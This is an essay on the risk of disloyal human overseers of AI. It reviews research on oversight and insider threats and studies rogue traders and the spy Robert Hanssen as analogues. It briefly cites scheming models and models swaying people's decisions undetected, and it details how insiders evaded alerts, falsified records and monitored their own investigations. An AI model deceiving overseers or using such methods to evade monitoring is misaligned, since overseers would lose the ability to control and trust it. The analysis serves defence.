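# Trusted operators who caused disasters, and what they imply for the people who oversee AI

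## Why the human overseer needs examining

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people supervise an AI system and can correct it, overrule it or switch it off. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The companies that build the most capable models also rely on it, especially in the weeks or months when their own staff use a new model before its public release. A plan for keeping such a model safe usually combines several technical protections with a person as the final check, who reads the alert, refuses the dangerous step or orders the shutdown.

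Many of these plans don't cover what happens if that person is disloyal, ill, or secretly being paid by someone else. Banks, intelligence services, airlines, nuclear plants and laboratories have all put people in positions of great trust, usually after vetting them, and occasionally one of those people has caused a disaster. How far this experience applies to the people who oversee AI depends on what overseers do, which past cases resemble their situation, and how often such cases happen.

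### An assumption that researchers name and then leave

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer achieves this if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have causal power, such as a working stop button. They must know enough about the system to see a risk coming and to know which action would avert it. They must have self-control, meaning a sound state of mind and the freedom to act. Finally, they must have "fitting intentions", meaning they want to avert the risk.

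Illness or a threat to the overseer's family undermines self-control, and a bribe or a grudge undermines fitting intentions. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are enough to make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who understands exactly what the system is doing, could stop it and chooses not to is therefore fully to blame and useless as a safeguard. Most efforts to improve oversight give the overseer more power and knowledge, through better controls or clearer explanations of the system's behaviour, and these help a disloyal overseer as much as a loyal one.

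Research on human oversight has mostly examined conditions other than the overseer's intentions. Critics of oversight ask whether people can do the job, since they tend to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, though the evidence on that is mixed. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) observes that the debate has overlooked whether oversight is secure, although an organisation might hire a malicious person as an overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges in passing that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly, though satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

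Company documents show a similar gap. Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) for the claim that its models cannot yet scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims behind their developers' backs. Part of the argument assumes that the company will oversee models used internally at least as strongly and as well as it oversees human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case that the company asserted this baseline without demonstrating it. The reviewers' objection is mostly about how AI differs from staff, but the comparison also raises the simpler question of how well organisations have overseen their staff.

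Some plans do mention disloyal employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the relevant passages. OpenAI writes that its safeguards must hold against malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. Anthropic, in its Risk Report of February 2026, put sophisticated insiders out of scope because defending against them would take security investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues want companies to report their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since publishing them would help malicious insiders. This is sensible advice, but it will make it hard for outsiders to judge how good the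 defences are.

### What overseers do, and the harm each could do

An overseer is a person whose job is to approve, monitor, grade, correct or shut down an AI system, or to guard the access that makes this possible. In practice, different people do different parts of the job.

- Some approve an AI's actions. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) asks for permission before it changes important code or spends money, and a person says yes or no. A disloyal approver can say yes to the one request that matters. Approvers say yes to most requests, so nothing about it looks odd.
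- Others read alerts. Monitoring software marks suspicious behaviour, and a person decides what to pass up the line. That person can close an alert without acting on it, or tell an accomplice what sets the alarm off.
- Graders judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgments to train it. A dishonest grader can reward the wrong behaviour. One among thousands moves a model very little, while whoever writes the grading instructions could move it a lot. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, note that many companies give this work to poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown.
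- Testers look for dangerous abilities or bad conduct. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, the evaluation organisation METR assessed the risk from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A corrupt tester could pass a model that ought to fail. Testers may also handle "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters and would be of real use to somebody planning an attack.
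- A few people hold access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and can train its safety measures away.
- Somebody has the authority to order a shutdown. He or she can refuse, or delay until it is too late. A needless shutdown could do harm as well, if a hospital or a power grid had come to depend on the system.

Delaney and colleagues sort the damage that a rogue employee could do with an internal model into sabotage of the company's research (including the training of later models), catastrophic misuse such as weapons development, and theft of the weights. Several oversight jobs also allow a person to do harm by doing nothing. A log may record someone copying the weights, but if an overseer lets an alert lapse, the trace is much the same whether they did so deliberately or because they were tired.

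Delaney and colleagues break the risk down into means, motive and opportunity. An overseer's job provides the opportunity. The models increasingly provide the means, since a capable model can help its user do things he could not do alone. That leaves motive for an employer to work on, through vetting and deterrence, but Delaney and colleagues doubt that even world-class personnel security can remove the risk.

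### Trusted operators, and how to count them

From here on, "insider" means anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets, whether loyal or not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves the word for an adversary with such access, as Bunn and Sagan (2014) point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, and Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust. The neutral sense is useful because anyone who wants to know how often insiders turn bad has to count the ones who did not.

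A trusted operator is a person whom an organisation has authorised, usually after vetting, to do something that could cause great harm. Airline pilots are trusted operators, as are traders who commit a bank's money. Most overseers of powerful AI would be too, although a gig worker who grades AI answers at home may have had little or no real vetting.

A past case belongs in the record if the person held authorised access, the organisation had vetted or otherwise come to trust that person, and the person knowingly misused that access. This excludes a thief who steals a password, because the thief was never authorised, and a trader who loses a fortune on bets that his managers allowed, because he did not knowingly misuse his access.

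An operator can act knowingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Bunn and Sagan mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that its security needed improving and to earn a reward for his diligence. If the allegation is true, he meets the test. Coerced operators are harder to classify. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers held the families of two Northern Bank managers to make them open a vault that required both of them, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. People coerced this way know what they are doing, so they meet the letter of the test, but they are not acting out of disloyalty.

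The test leaves out honest error, which official definitions often include. The American government's definition of insider threat covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. There are two reasons to exclude honest error. First, the remedies differ, since rest, training and checklists reduce mistakes but do little to stop someone who is trying to do harm. Second, a rate that combines mistakes with deliberate harm would not measure how common either one is.

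The exclusion has a drawback, though, and it is larger when the subject is AI. Bunn and Sagan warn nuclear managers not to focus only on malice, and quote a security specialist who thinks careless and complacent employees are the greater danger. An AI system may also make an honest overseer fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that models in Google DeepMind's own tests swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. So the record of betrayal covers only part of what can go wrong with a human overseer, and it may well be the smaller part.

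Counting past cases requires deciding which ones to count. Suppose an insurer has to price a policy for an eighteen-year-old who passed her driving test last week. Nobody can know whether she will crash, so the insurer looks at other newly licensed eighteen-year-olds. If 60 in every 1,000 crashed last year, it starts from a chance of six per cent a year. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to a new case to predict it from them. The six per cent is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in that class. Most of the disagreement is over which class to use, because she is also a rural driver and the owner of an old car, and each of those groups would give a different figure.

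The natural way to measure the risk from trusted operators is the chance of serious misuse per person per year in post. Figures that look like base rates often measure something else. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That is a good reason to watch the guards, but it doesn't show what share of guards steal, because the figure leaves out those who never did.

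### Where the comparison comes from

Nuclear security specialists have studied disasters in other fields for decades. Bunn and Sagan draw on two RAND Corporation studies, from 1980 and 1990, that used ordinary major crimes as analogues for threats to nuclear sites. Their own guide grew partly out of a 2011 workshop and takes its cases from intelligence agencies, armies, bodyguards, banks, the gambling industry and drug manufacturers. They looked to other fields because nuclear operators routinely shared reports of accidents but had nothing comparable for security incidents, so managers knew little about what had gone wrong elsewhere. The guide offers ten lessons, each based on failures that Bunn and Sagan chose because they were instructive, so the cases can prove that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it is.

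One of those cases resembles the overseer's position. In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats after ordering an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Her security staff reorganised to stop an attack from outside. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she felt she could hardly claim to be secular while removing people of one community from her own house. Two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that guards can be part of the threat, and they argue elsewhere that the people who know most about an organisation's defences should face especially strong review.

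Writers on AI have recently applied the same body of experience to AI systems themselves. Martin, who works on protective security, and Mercer, an AI researcher, made the case first in a RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, and then at greater length. They complain that specialists in personnel security hardly think about AI and that AI experts hardly think about insiders. They propose replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition of an insider, so that it covers AI systems, and describing human and AI insiders by features such as how covertly they act and how much access they have. Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, cite Robert Hanssen, Ana Montes, Edward Snowden and other Americans who misused secret access. They argue that a misaligned model (one whose goals depart from what its developers intended) on a classified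 network poses a risk functionally indistinguishable from theirs. They want the government to test and monitor such models as it vets and monitors its cleared staff.

That is a reasonable use of the record, but it treats the human institution as the safeguard, with people running the tests, reading the monitoring and withdrawing the model's access. What the record implies about the human who watches the model has had much less attention. Two of Martin and Mercer's observations apply directly to that person. Most known human insiders turned after they had joined, so a check at hiring would have found nothing to object to. Many personnel security practices also rest on little evidence, perhaps partly because, as they write in their commentary, the best insiders may never be discovered. Any record of trusted operators who did harm includes only those who were caught.

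Four groups of cases are documented well enough to study closely, and each exposes a different weakness. Rogue traders, who made and hid bets their banks had not authorised, could often falsify the records others used to check their work. Spies inside intelligence services could watch the hunt for them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent convicted of espionage in 2001, searched the bureau's own database for his name. The co-pilot who flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps in 2015 had locked the captain out of the cockpit behind a door built to stop hijackers. Staff at nuclear plants and laboratories have used the expertise they were hired for to damage equipment or misuse dangerous material, and such damage can be mistaken for an accidental fault.

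## Rogue traders who falsified the record of their own trades

Banks know that a trader may be tempted to cheat, so they arrange for other people to see every trade. The traders who caused the most famous losses got past those people mainly by falsifying the records everyone else relied on.

### How a bank checks a trader

A trader works in a bank's front office and decides what to buy and sell. Back-office staff confirm each trade with the counterparty (whoever is on the other side of it), pay or collect the money, and compare the bank's books with outside statements. Large banks also have a middle office, whose staff record trades and make a first check of each trader's positions and profits. Risk managers limit how much a desk may put at risk and check its positions against those limits.

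These limits often apply to the net position. Suppose a trader buys €100 million of German shares and also sells €100 million of futures on the same shares. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.) If the shares fall, he loses on the purchase and gains about as much on the sale, so the bank has almost nothing at risk. A trader who has only bought is "long" and loses when the price falls, while one who has only sold is "short" and loses when it rises. Anyone who can record a fake sale alongside a real purchase can therefore make a huge bet appear to carry almost no risk.

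The hardest check to evade comes from outside the bank. Futures exchanges require a deposit, or margin, on each contract, and every day they collect more cash from whoever is losing. A trader can enter fake trades on his bank's computer, but he still needs real cash to pay the exchange.

### Nick Leeson and account 88888

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, part of Britain's oldest merchant bank, in 1992. The bank's London office allowed him to carry out clients' orders and to do what Barings called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka. When the two prices differed slightly, he was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one at the same moment, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Every purchase would have a matching sale, so there was little risk.

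Leeson also ran the back office, so he had the final say over the confirmations, reconciliations and payments that should have exposed him. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws heavily on the official inquiry, compares this to letting a cashier bank the day's takings without anyone checking the sum against the till.

In July 1992 his office opened account 88888 as an error account, for trades that staff could not immediately reconcile. Leeson asked a systems consultant to drop it from the daily reports to London, then used it for unauthorized bets. He lost money on them almost from the beginning, and had to remove the losses from the accounts London could see. His main method, according to the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), was the cross trade, in which one firm is both buyer and seller. Exchange rules permitted this at the market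 price. Leeson crossed trades between 88888 and the switching accounts, then had the settlement staff change the prices in the office's books. On 23 January 1995, for example, 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts at 17,810 on the exchange floor, but the books recorded an average price of 18,815. The difference, about ¥1.5 billion, appeared as profit in a switching account and as an extra loss in 88888. The staff also split such trades into several pieces, so that Barings' Tokyo office would think they had happened at different times of day.

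As a result, managers in London believed that Leeson had made $46 million in 1994 and proposed a bonus of $720,000, when he had lost $296 million.

Leeson still needed cash for the margin, and Barings sent it. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons the inquiry had found that London had advanced the money without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers seem to have thought they were lending to clients, yet they never asked why they had lent more than £300 million against client collateral of about £31 million. The consultant had removed the hidden account from the trading reports, but the margin file that went to London still contained it. On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to complain about a $100 million margin shortfall in the account, which it identified by its number, 88888.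 The Independent reported that the exchange's head of audit thought it unacceptable that Barings couldn't explain the shortfall just because Leeson was away.

By August 1994, Barings' own auditors had called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank. Simon Jones, the chief operating officer of Barings' securities business in Singapore, told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately. Leeson kept them all, and no senior manager in London checked. The auditors had also given managers a reason to leave him alone by warning in the same report, quoted in The Independent, that losing him to a competitor "would speed erosion of Barings Futures Singapore's profitability".

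Leeson also sold more than 37,000 pairs of options over fourteen months. He collected a fee for each pair, which cost him little or nothing as long as the Nikkei stayed roughly where it was, but his possible loss if it fell had no practical limit. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and the index dropped. Three days later he bought 10,814 Nikkei futures for the hidden account. Nobody is sure whether he thought the market had overreacted or hoped his own buying would hold the price up. He held 27,158 of these futures by 27 January and more than 55,000 by 22 February.

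According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), at one point in early February Leeson had recovered everything he had lost since the new year. Then all his markets moved against him for two weeks, and a quarter of the bank's eventual gross losses came on a single day. The losses were £827 million when Barings collapsed and £927 million after the administrators had closed his positions, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. In December 1995 Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore to deceiving the auditors and cheating the exchange, and was sentenced to six and a half years.

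About three-quarters of the loss came in the last eight weeks before Barings collapsed, so earlier discovery would have greatly reduced the damage. At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was a little over £200 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived a loss of that size, but The Independent reported that investigators had evidence the bank was already technically bankrupt by then.

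### Why the last loss is so large

A simplified example shows why a rogue trader's losses end up so much larger than they began. A trader bets £1 million at even odds. If he loses, he hides the loss and bets £2 million, then £4 million, doubling the bet after each loss. One win at any stage recovers everything and leaves him £1 million ahead, so he always has a reason to try again.

| Bet | Stake | Total lost if this bet fails too | Chance of losing every bet so far |
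|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | £1 million | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | £2 million | £3 million | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | £8 million | £15 million | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | £32 million | £63 million | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | £128 million | £255 million | 1 in 256 |
| 10 | £512 million | £1,023 million | 1 in 1,024 |

If he can't raise the money for a ninth bet, he ends up £1 million ahead 255 times out of 256 and £255 million behind the other time, so on average he gains nothing. He has exchanged frequent small losses for a rare large one, about half of which comes from the final bet. If he repeats the sequence a hundred times, the chance of at least one such loss is about 32 per cent.

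Leeson's losses grew in a similar way, though his bets did not double as neatly. He lost about £2 million in 1992, £21 million in 1993, £185 million in 1994 and £619 million in two months of 1995. Selling options has a similarly lopsided payoff, with a fee most months and occasionally a catastrophic loss.

Concealment allows the sequence to continue until the bank runs out of money or somebody finds the trader. If his books were honest, he would reach his risk limit after two or three bets, and somebody would tell him to stop. The table also implies that a count of known cases may miss many others, because most people who try this will recover their loss and close the secret account, and their employers may never learn that it existed.

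### Jérôme Kerviel and the 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel worked in the middle office of the French bank Société Générale before he became a trader there, so he knew how the bank carried out its checks on traders. He traded turbo warrants, options that expire as soon as the price of the underlying share or index crosses a set barrier. He was supposed to hedge what he sold to clients, but from 2005 he also made large unhedged bets, first on individual shares and later on futures on the German DAX and other indices.

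*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's own inspectors, gives the fullest account. It identified 947 invented trades that made Kerviel's positions look hedged. Kerviel would buy real futures, then enter a fictitious sale with a start date more than a month away. By market custom, nobody would ask the counterparty to confirm such a trade until a few days before that date. He cancelled the sale before anyone asked and entered another. For some trades he named a subsidiary of the bank as counterparty, because staff reconciled trades within the group only once a month. For hundreds of others he entered "pending" as the counterparty or left the field blank.

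He had to hide his profits too, since a large profit would have revealed a large bet. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a fictitious purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a fictitious sale of the same number at €53, creating a false loss of €22.7 million without changing his position. He also used provisions, which are accounting adjustments that assistants make to correct a valuation. The bank checked them only at the end of the month, so he entered them after one check and removed them before the next.

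Kerviel's desk at Société Générale had no manager from January to April 2007. In March he approved the earnings of his own main trading account, and by the end of that month he had a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. It reached about €30 billion in July and again in October. He closed it in November and finished the year with a secret profit of about €1.5 billion. In the first eighteen days of January 2008 he bet €49 billion that share indices would rise. eWeek noted that this was more than the bank's market value. The bank sold the position in three days for a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profit.

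Kerviel therefore only partly fits the pattern of a trader chasing his losses, because he was well ahead when he made his largest bet. Concealment and ever larger bets were enough to cause the disaster, even without a loss to recover. The inspectors found no sign that he took money for himself, but he had moved part of the hidden gains into his official results, which would have raised his bonus. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, he received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and received half of that.

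Between mid-2006 and January 2008 the bank's control staff raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading. The inspectors later traced 39 directly to the fraud and another 25 indirectly. One invented trade was due to mature on a Saturday. In July 2007 staff noticed a trade worth €7 billion with a counterparty that did not exist, and a negative provision of €4 billion. The inspectors concluded that the staff had nearly always followed their procedures, but the procedures told them to clear up discrepancies. Kerviel would explain the anomaly, sometimes with a forged email, and then cancel or correct the trade, and staff closed the alert. Few procedures told staff to report a strange explanation to a superior, however large the sum, and few of them did. He also varied his methods, so the questions were spread among different teams and no team saw them all.

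Those clerks had much the same job as somebody who reads alerts about an AI system. The inspectors suspected one of them, a trading assistant, of helping Kerviel, though the courts tried only Kerviel. The others appear to have been honest, but they still repeatedly closed alerts based on what he told them.

The margin payments should have exposed him as well. From April 2007, his main trading account made up on average a quarter of the net deposits that its division owed its Frankfurt broker, and up to 60 per cent in early November. The staff who paid the deposits worked from the total and didn't know that one of the broker's accounts held only his trades. A monthly breakdown existed, but it went to a manager five levels above him. In November 2007 the German futures exchange, Eurex, asked about his strategy and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion,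 in two hours. The bank's compliance staff passed his own explanations on to Eurex.

A copy of the data that Kerviel could not change finally exposed him. In early January 2008 he moved eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to an outside firm that had no collateral agreement with the bank, so a huge risk appeared on the monitoring screen on 7 January. Staff suspected a typing error. Kerviel gave an explanation that one of them later admitted she had not understood. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and by the next morning the alert had gone and the risk department regarded the matter as closed. But the accountants who worked out how much capital the bank had to hold were using data from 8 January, so the eight trades were still there when they ran the calculation a week later. They kept asking about the trades. Kerviel named a different counterparty and forged its confirmation.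 At a meeting late on Friday 18 January somebody proposed ringing that counterparty the next day, and the call revealed that the trade was fictitious.

### Later cases

John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, lost $691 million in bets that he hid from about 1997 until 2002. Allfirst's owner, Allied Irish Banks, commissioned an inquiry from Eugene Ludwig, a former American bank regulator. Ludwig's report of March 2002 found that Rusnak had invented pairs of options that seemed to cancel each other out. He persuaded the back office that it need not confirm them, since no cash changed hands. He also corrupted the exchange rates that staff used to value his positions, which reached them through his own computer. The bank had declined to pay about $10,000 for a separate feed.

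Kweku Adoboli, who had started in UBS's operations department, lost the bank $2.3 billion in London in 2011. Like Kerviel, he used fictitious hedges and trades with late settlement dates. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million in 2012. According to its notice, the bank's system let traders book trades with an internal counterparty without enough detail, and support staff thought their main job was to help the trading desk. The staff had accepted requests to suspend $1.6 billion of profit and loss without questioning them. A jury convicted Adoboli of fraud and acquitted him of false accounting.

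The size of a loss depends partly on what the trader deals in and how soon somebody checks. At NatWest in the 1990s, Kyriacos Papouis hid £77 million in losses by mispricing his options over two years, according to FX Markets' *NatWest Finds Lax Internal Controls As Factor Behind Concealed Losses*. His trades were real, but their recorded values were false. Travis Klein, a metals trader at the London branch of Macquarie Bank, caused a smaller loss. He recorded more than 400 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses, and undoing them cost the bank about $58 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the branch £13 million in November 2024. It found that Macquarie had already known about some of the weaknesses Klein exploited, as Barings had known about Leeson's double role.

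### Did the managers know?

Kerviel has said from the start that his superiors knew he was exceeding his limits, which they denied to police and prosecutors. Société Générale's inspectors accepted that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew his methods or the size of his positions. But they also found that his first manager had let him make one-way bets within the day, which were not part of his job, and had exchanged emails with him about them from November 2004. In July 2005 the same manager found a €10 million position that Kerviel had left open overnight, and reprimanded him without putting the reprimand on record. Later managers heard about incoherent explanations of his accounts in April and May 2007 and did nothing. Kerviel reported €25 million from trading for the bank itself in 2007, which placed him fifteenth among 143 traders. His arbitrage could account for only about €3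 million of that, and nobody examined the result.

The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in the answer, and they never interviewed the first manager because he had left. Mediapart describes another report, whose writer thought that the growing number of alerts in 2007 made the direct superior's ignorance "barely plausible". But the new manager may have been unaware of the fraud, since he had no experience of trading, checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, and never opened the database that listed each trade. PwC, which reviewed the affair for the bank, also found that the control staff had not kept pace with the growth in trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. There is strong evidence that managers tolerated small breaches, but much weaker evidence that anyone knowingly tolerated a €30 billion one.

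The dispute at Barings was mostly about how others could have failed to know what Leeson was doing. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry he had found the profits "pleasantly surprising". Ron Baker, who had run the bank's financial products group, alleged that executives in Singapore had covered up a £50 million fraud, according to the South China Morning Post's *Accusation of cover-up at Barings*. The inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone, because legal obstacles kept it from obtaining documents in Singapore and Leeson declined to cooperate. His solicitors said its conclusions were inaccurate in various respects but gave no details.

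The liquidators of Barings sued the auditors who had missed the fraud. Maitland Chambers' *Barings PLC (In Liquidation) & anor v Coopers & Lybrand* (2001) summarises the auditors' reply, which was that Leeson's profits were so incredible for the risk he reported that any competent bank would have seen through them unaided. In 2003 a High Court judge found the auditor Deloitte & Touche negligent over the 1992 and 1993 accounts but, The Independent reported, took into account a "very high level of fault" among local managers. French judges also divided the blame in Kerviel's case. In 2010 a Paris court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. In 2016 an appeal court at Versailles reduced that to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

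## Spies who worked inside the services that hunted them

Jérôme Kerviel could get round Société Générale's checks partly because he had once worked among the people who carried them out. A spy in a counter-intelligence service is even better placed to avoid detection, because he still works among the people whose job is to catch spies.

Counter-intelligence is the work of finding and stopping other countries' spies. Its staff watch foreign intelligence officers, run double agents (people who only pretend to spy for the other side) and try to recruit officers of the opposing service. These recruits are especially valuable because they can sometimes name a mole, a spy inside one's own service. Staff also look for moles by checking who knew about operations that the enemy broke up. If 200 people knew about one such operation and 150 knew about another, but only 12 knew about both, investigators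 would start with those 12.

A mole in the office that hunts spies can undermine all of its work. He can give the other side the names of recruits who might expose him. He can also read the file on the search for a mole, see whom his colleagues suspect, and stop spying until the danger has passed.

### Robert Hanssen's three periods of spying

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career on Soviet counter-intelligence. The fullest public account of his case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The office's investigators examined more than 368,000 pages and interviewed Hanssen at length.

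Hanssen began spying in November 1979, eight months after he joined a counter-intelligence squad in New York. Before that he had spent hours in an unmonitored file room, reading about the FBI's Soviet sources. He delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, and received at least $21,000 over the next year and a half. One of the people he betrayed was a GRU officer, codenamed Top Hat, who had long spied for the Americans. According to *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by a commission led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster, Hanssen named Top Hat because he feared the man might be a threat to him. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer also spying for Moscow, later named Top Hat too, and the Soviets eventually executed him.

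Hanssen stopped spying in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in the basement with a message from the GRU. He started again in October 1985, this time for the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, and without revealing his name. In an early letter, he warned of "certain risks to my security", meaning three KGB officers who were working for the Americans. Ames gave Moscow the same names at about the same time. The Soviets executed two of the men and sentenced the third to fifteen years' hard labour.

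Over the next six years Hanssen gave the KGB thousands of pages, including American plans for nuclear war and the FBI's review of possible Soviet moles. He also told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official, for spying. The Soviets warned Bloch, who avoided prosecution. For part of this time Hanssen worked in the division that inspects the FBI's field offices, and he passed its inspection reports to the KGB.

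Hanssen broke off contact in December 1991. He later put this down to guilt, but the inspector general's investigators were sceptical. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and he knew that the FBI and CIA had just started a joint hunt for moles.

In July 1993 Robert Hanssen approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building and introduced himself as an FBI agent. The officer refused his package. The Russians apparently took this for an American provocation and protested formally, so the FBI opened an investigation. Hanssen followed it on the bureau's computers, and it didn't identify him. He returned to the KGB's successor in 1999 and spied for it until his arrest.

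Hanssen told Webster's panel that he had wanted "to get a little money" because he was supporting a family in New York on an FBI salary. The inspector general's investigators thought money was only part of his motive, and pointed to his low self-esteem, his fascination with espionage, his wish to feel cleverer than his colleagues and his belief that nobody would catch him. These explanations rely heavily on what Hanssen said after his arrest, while cooperating under a plea agreement.

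### What he could see, and what nobody looked at

From 1995 Hanssen was the FBI's liaison officer at a State Department office. The job took a few hours a day, and for six years nobody supervised him or reviewed his performance. He had a computer connected to the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's database of case files. He regularly searched it for his own name and home address, and for the places where he and the Russians left packages for each other. As long as he found nothing, he could assume he was safe.

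In the spring of 1999 he used the same database to find documents about the FBI's search for a mole, who was him. The investigators had not meant to put those documents on the system, but staff uploaded many of them by mistake or because they were poorly trained.

The system could also record who had searched for what. But the FBI did not review those records unless somebody had already made an allegation, and nobody had made one about Hanssen. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating. He had searched for his own drop sites, which would have been hard to explain innocently. Hanssen knew the FBI's defences well, and especially that nobody was checking. In November 2000 he assured the Russians that he knew "far better than most what minefields are laid".

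When colleagues noticed something, Hanssen explained it away, much as Kerviel had. In 1992 he broke into a senior colleague's computer, then reported it himself, saying he had wanted to demonstrate poor security. Technicians later found a password-breaking program on his machine at the State Department, and he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Nobody recorded either incident in his personnel or security file. In 1997 the FBI asked Earl Pitts, a former agent who had admitted spying for Moscow, whether he knew of other spies. Pitts did not know of any for certain, but mentioned that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. His questioners did not pursue this because the bureau already knew about it.

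A more direct warning had come from Hanssen's family. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the inspector general's investigators believed the supervisor had heard enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass it on.

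Hanssen never took a polygraph test in 25 years at the FBI. (Polygraph examiners measure physical reactions to questions, and experts dispute how accurate the results are.) His superiors moved him to the State Department because he had failed as a manager. The job there did not require a test, and the FBI never asked him to take one in any of his other posts. Government Executive's *FBI steps up lie-detector tests in wake of spy case* (2001) describes him as having avoided a test by accepting the transfer, which makes him sound more calculating than the evidence justifies. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the bureau's National Security Division argued for random testing, but the most senior managers refused, largely because they feared false positives.

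Hanssen thought a serious check of his finances would have deterred him most. He had put thousands of dollars of KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

### The innocent suspect

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important agent they had working against the Soviet Union. The FBI set up a six-person task force, which tried to work backwards from the losses. But record-keeping was so poor, and staff had shared secrets so freely, that nobody could work out who in the bureau had known about the two KGB officers the Soviets had arrested, so the task force investigated no one. In September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not explained the losses.

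Two later studies did no better. One reviewed old allegations in chronological order, had reached only the 1960s by late 1988, and ended the next summer before it got to the recent losses. The other examined more than 50 failed operations and suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely cause.

After the arrest of Ames, a mole in the CIA, the FBI looked for another mole who was reportedly even more damaging, and assumed that he also worked at the CIA. It settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer whom the inspector general does not name. The inspector general's investigators thought the choice was understandable at first, given what the FBI then knew. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence against Kelley, but the FBI squad became surer of his guilt because some of his behaviour seemed suspicious and they believed an objective process had led them to him.

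The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described Kelley as a major KGB mole, and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. Several senior FBI managers seriously doubted that he was the right man and expected the department to decline. The report left out these doubts. Throughout the search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting the mole might be one of them.

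Hanssen had done little to cause this mistake. The inspector general blamed it on the FBI's reluctance to suspect itself and on managers who deferred to the squad. But Hanssen did benefit from it. He discovered the investigation in 1999 and had Kelley's real name within a day. He says he went back to the Russians partly to warn them and "save" Kelley, so he seems to have believed Kelley was a spy as well. He was also deep in debt and hoped to make about $100,000.

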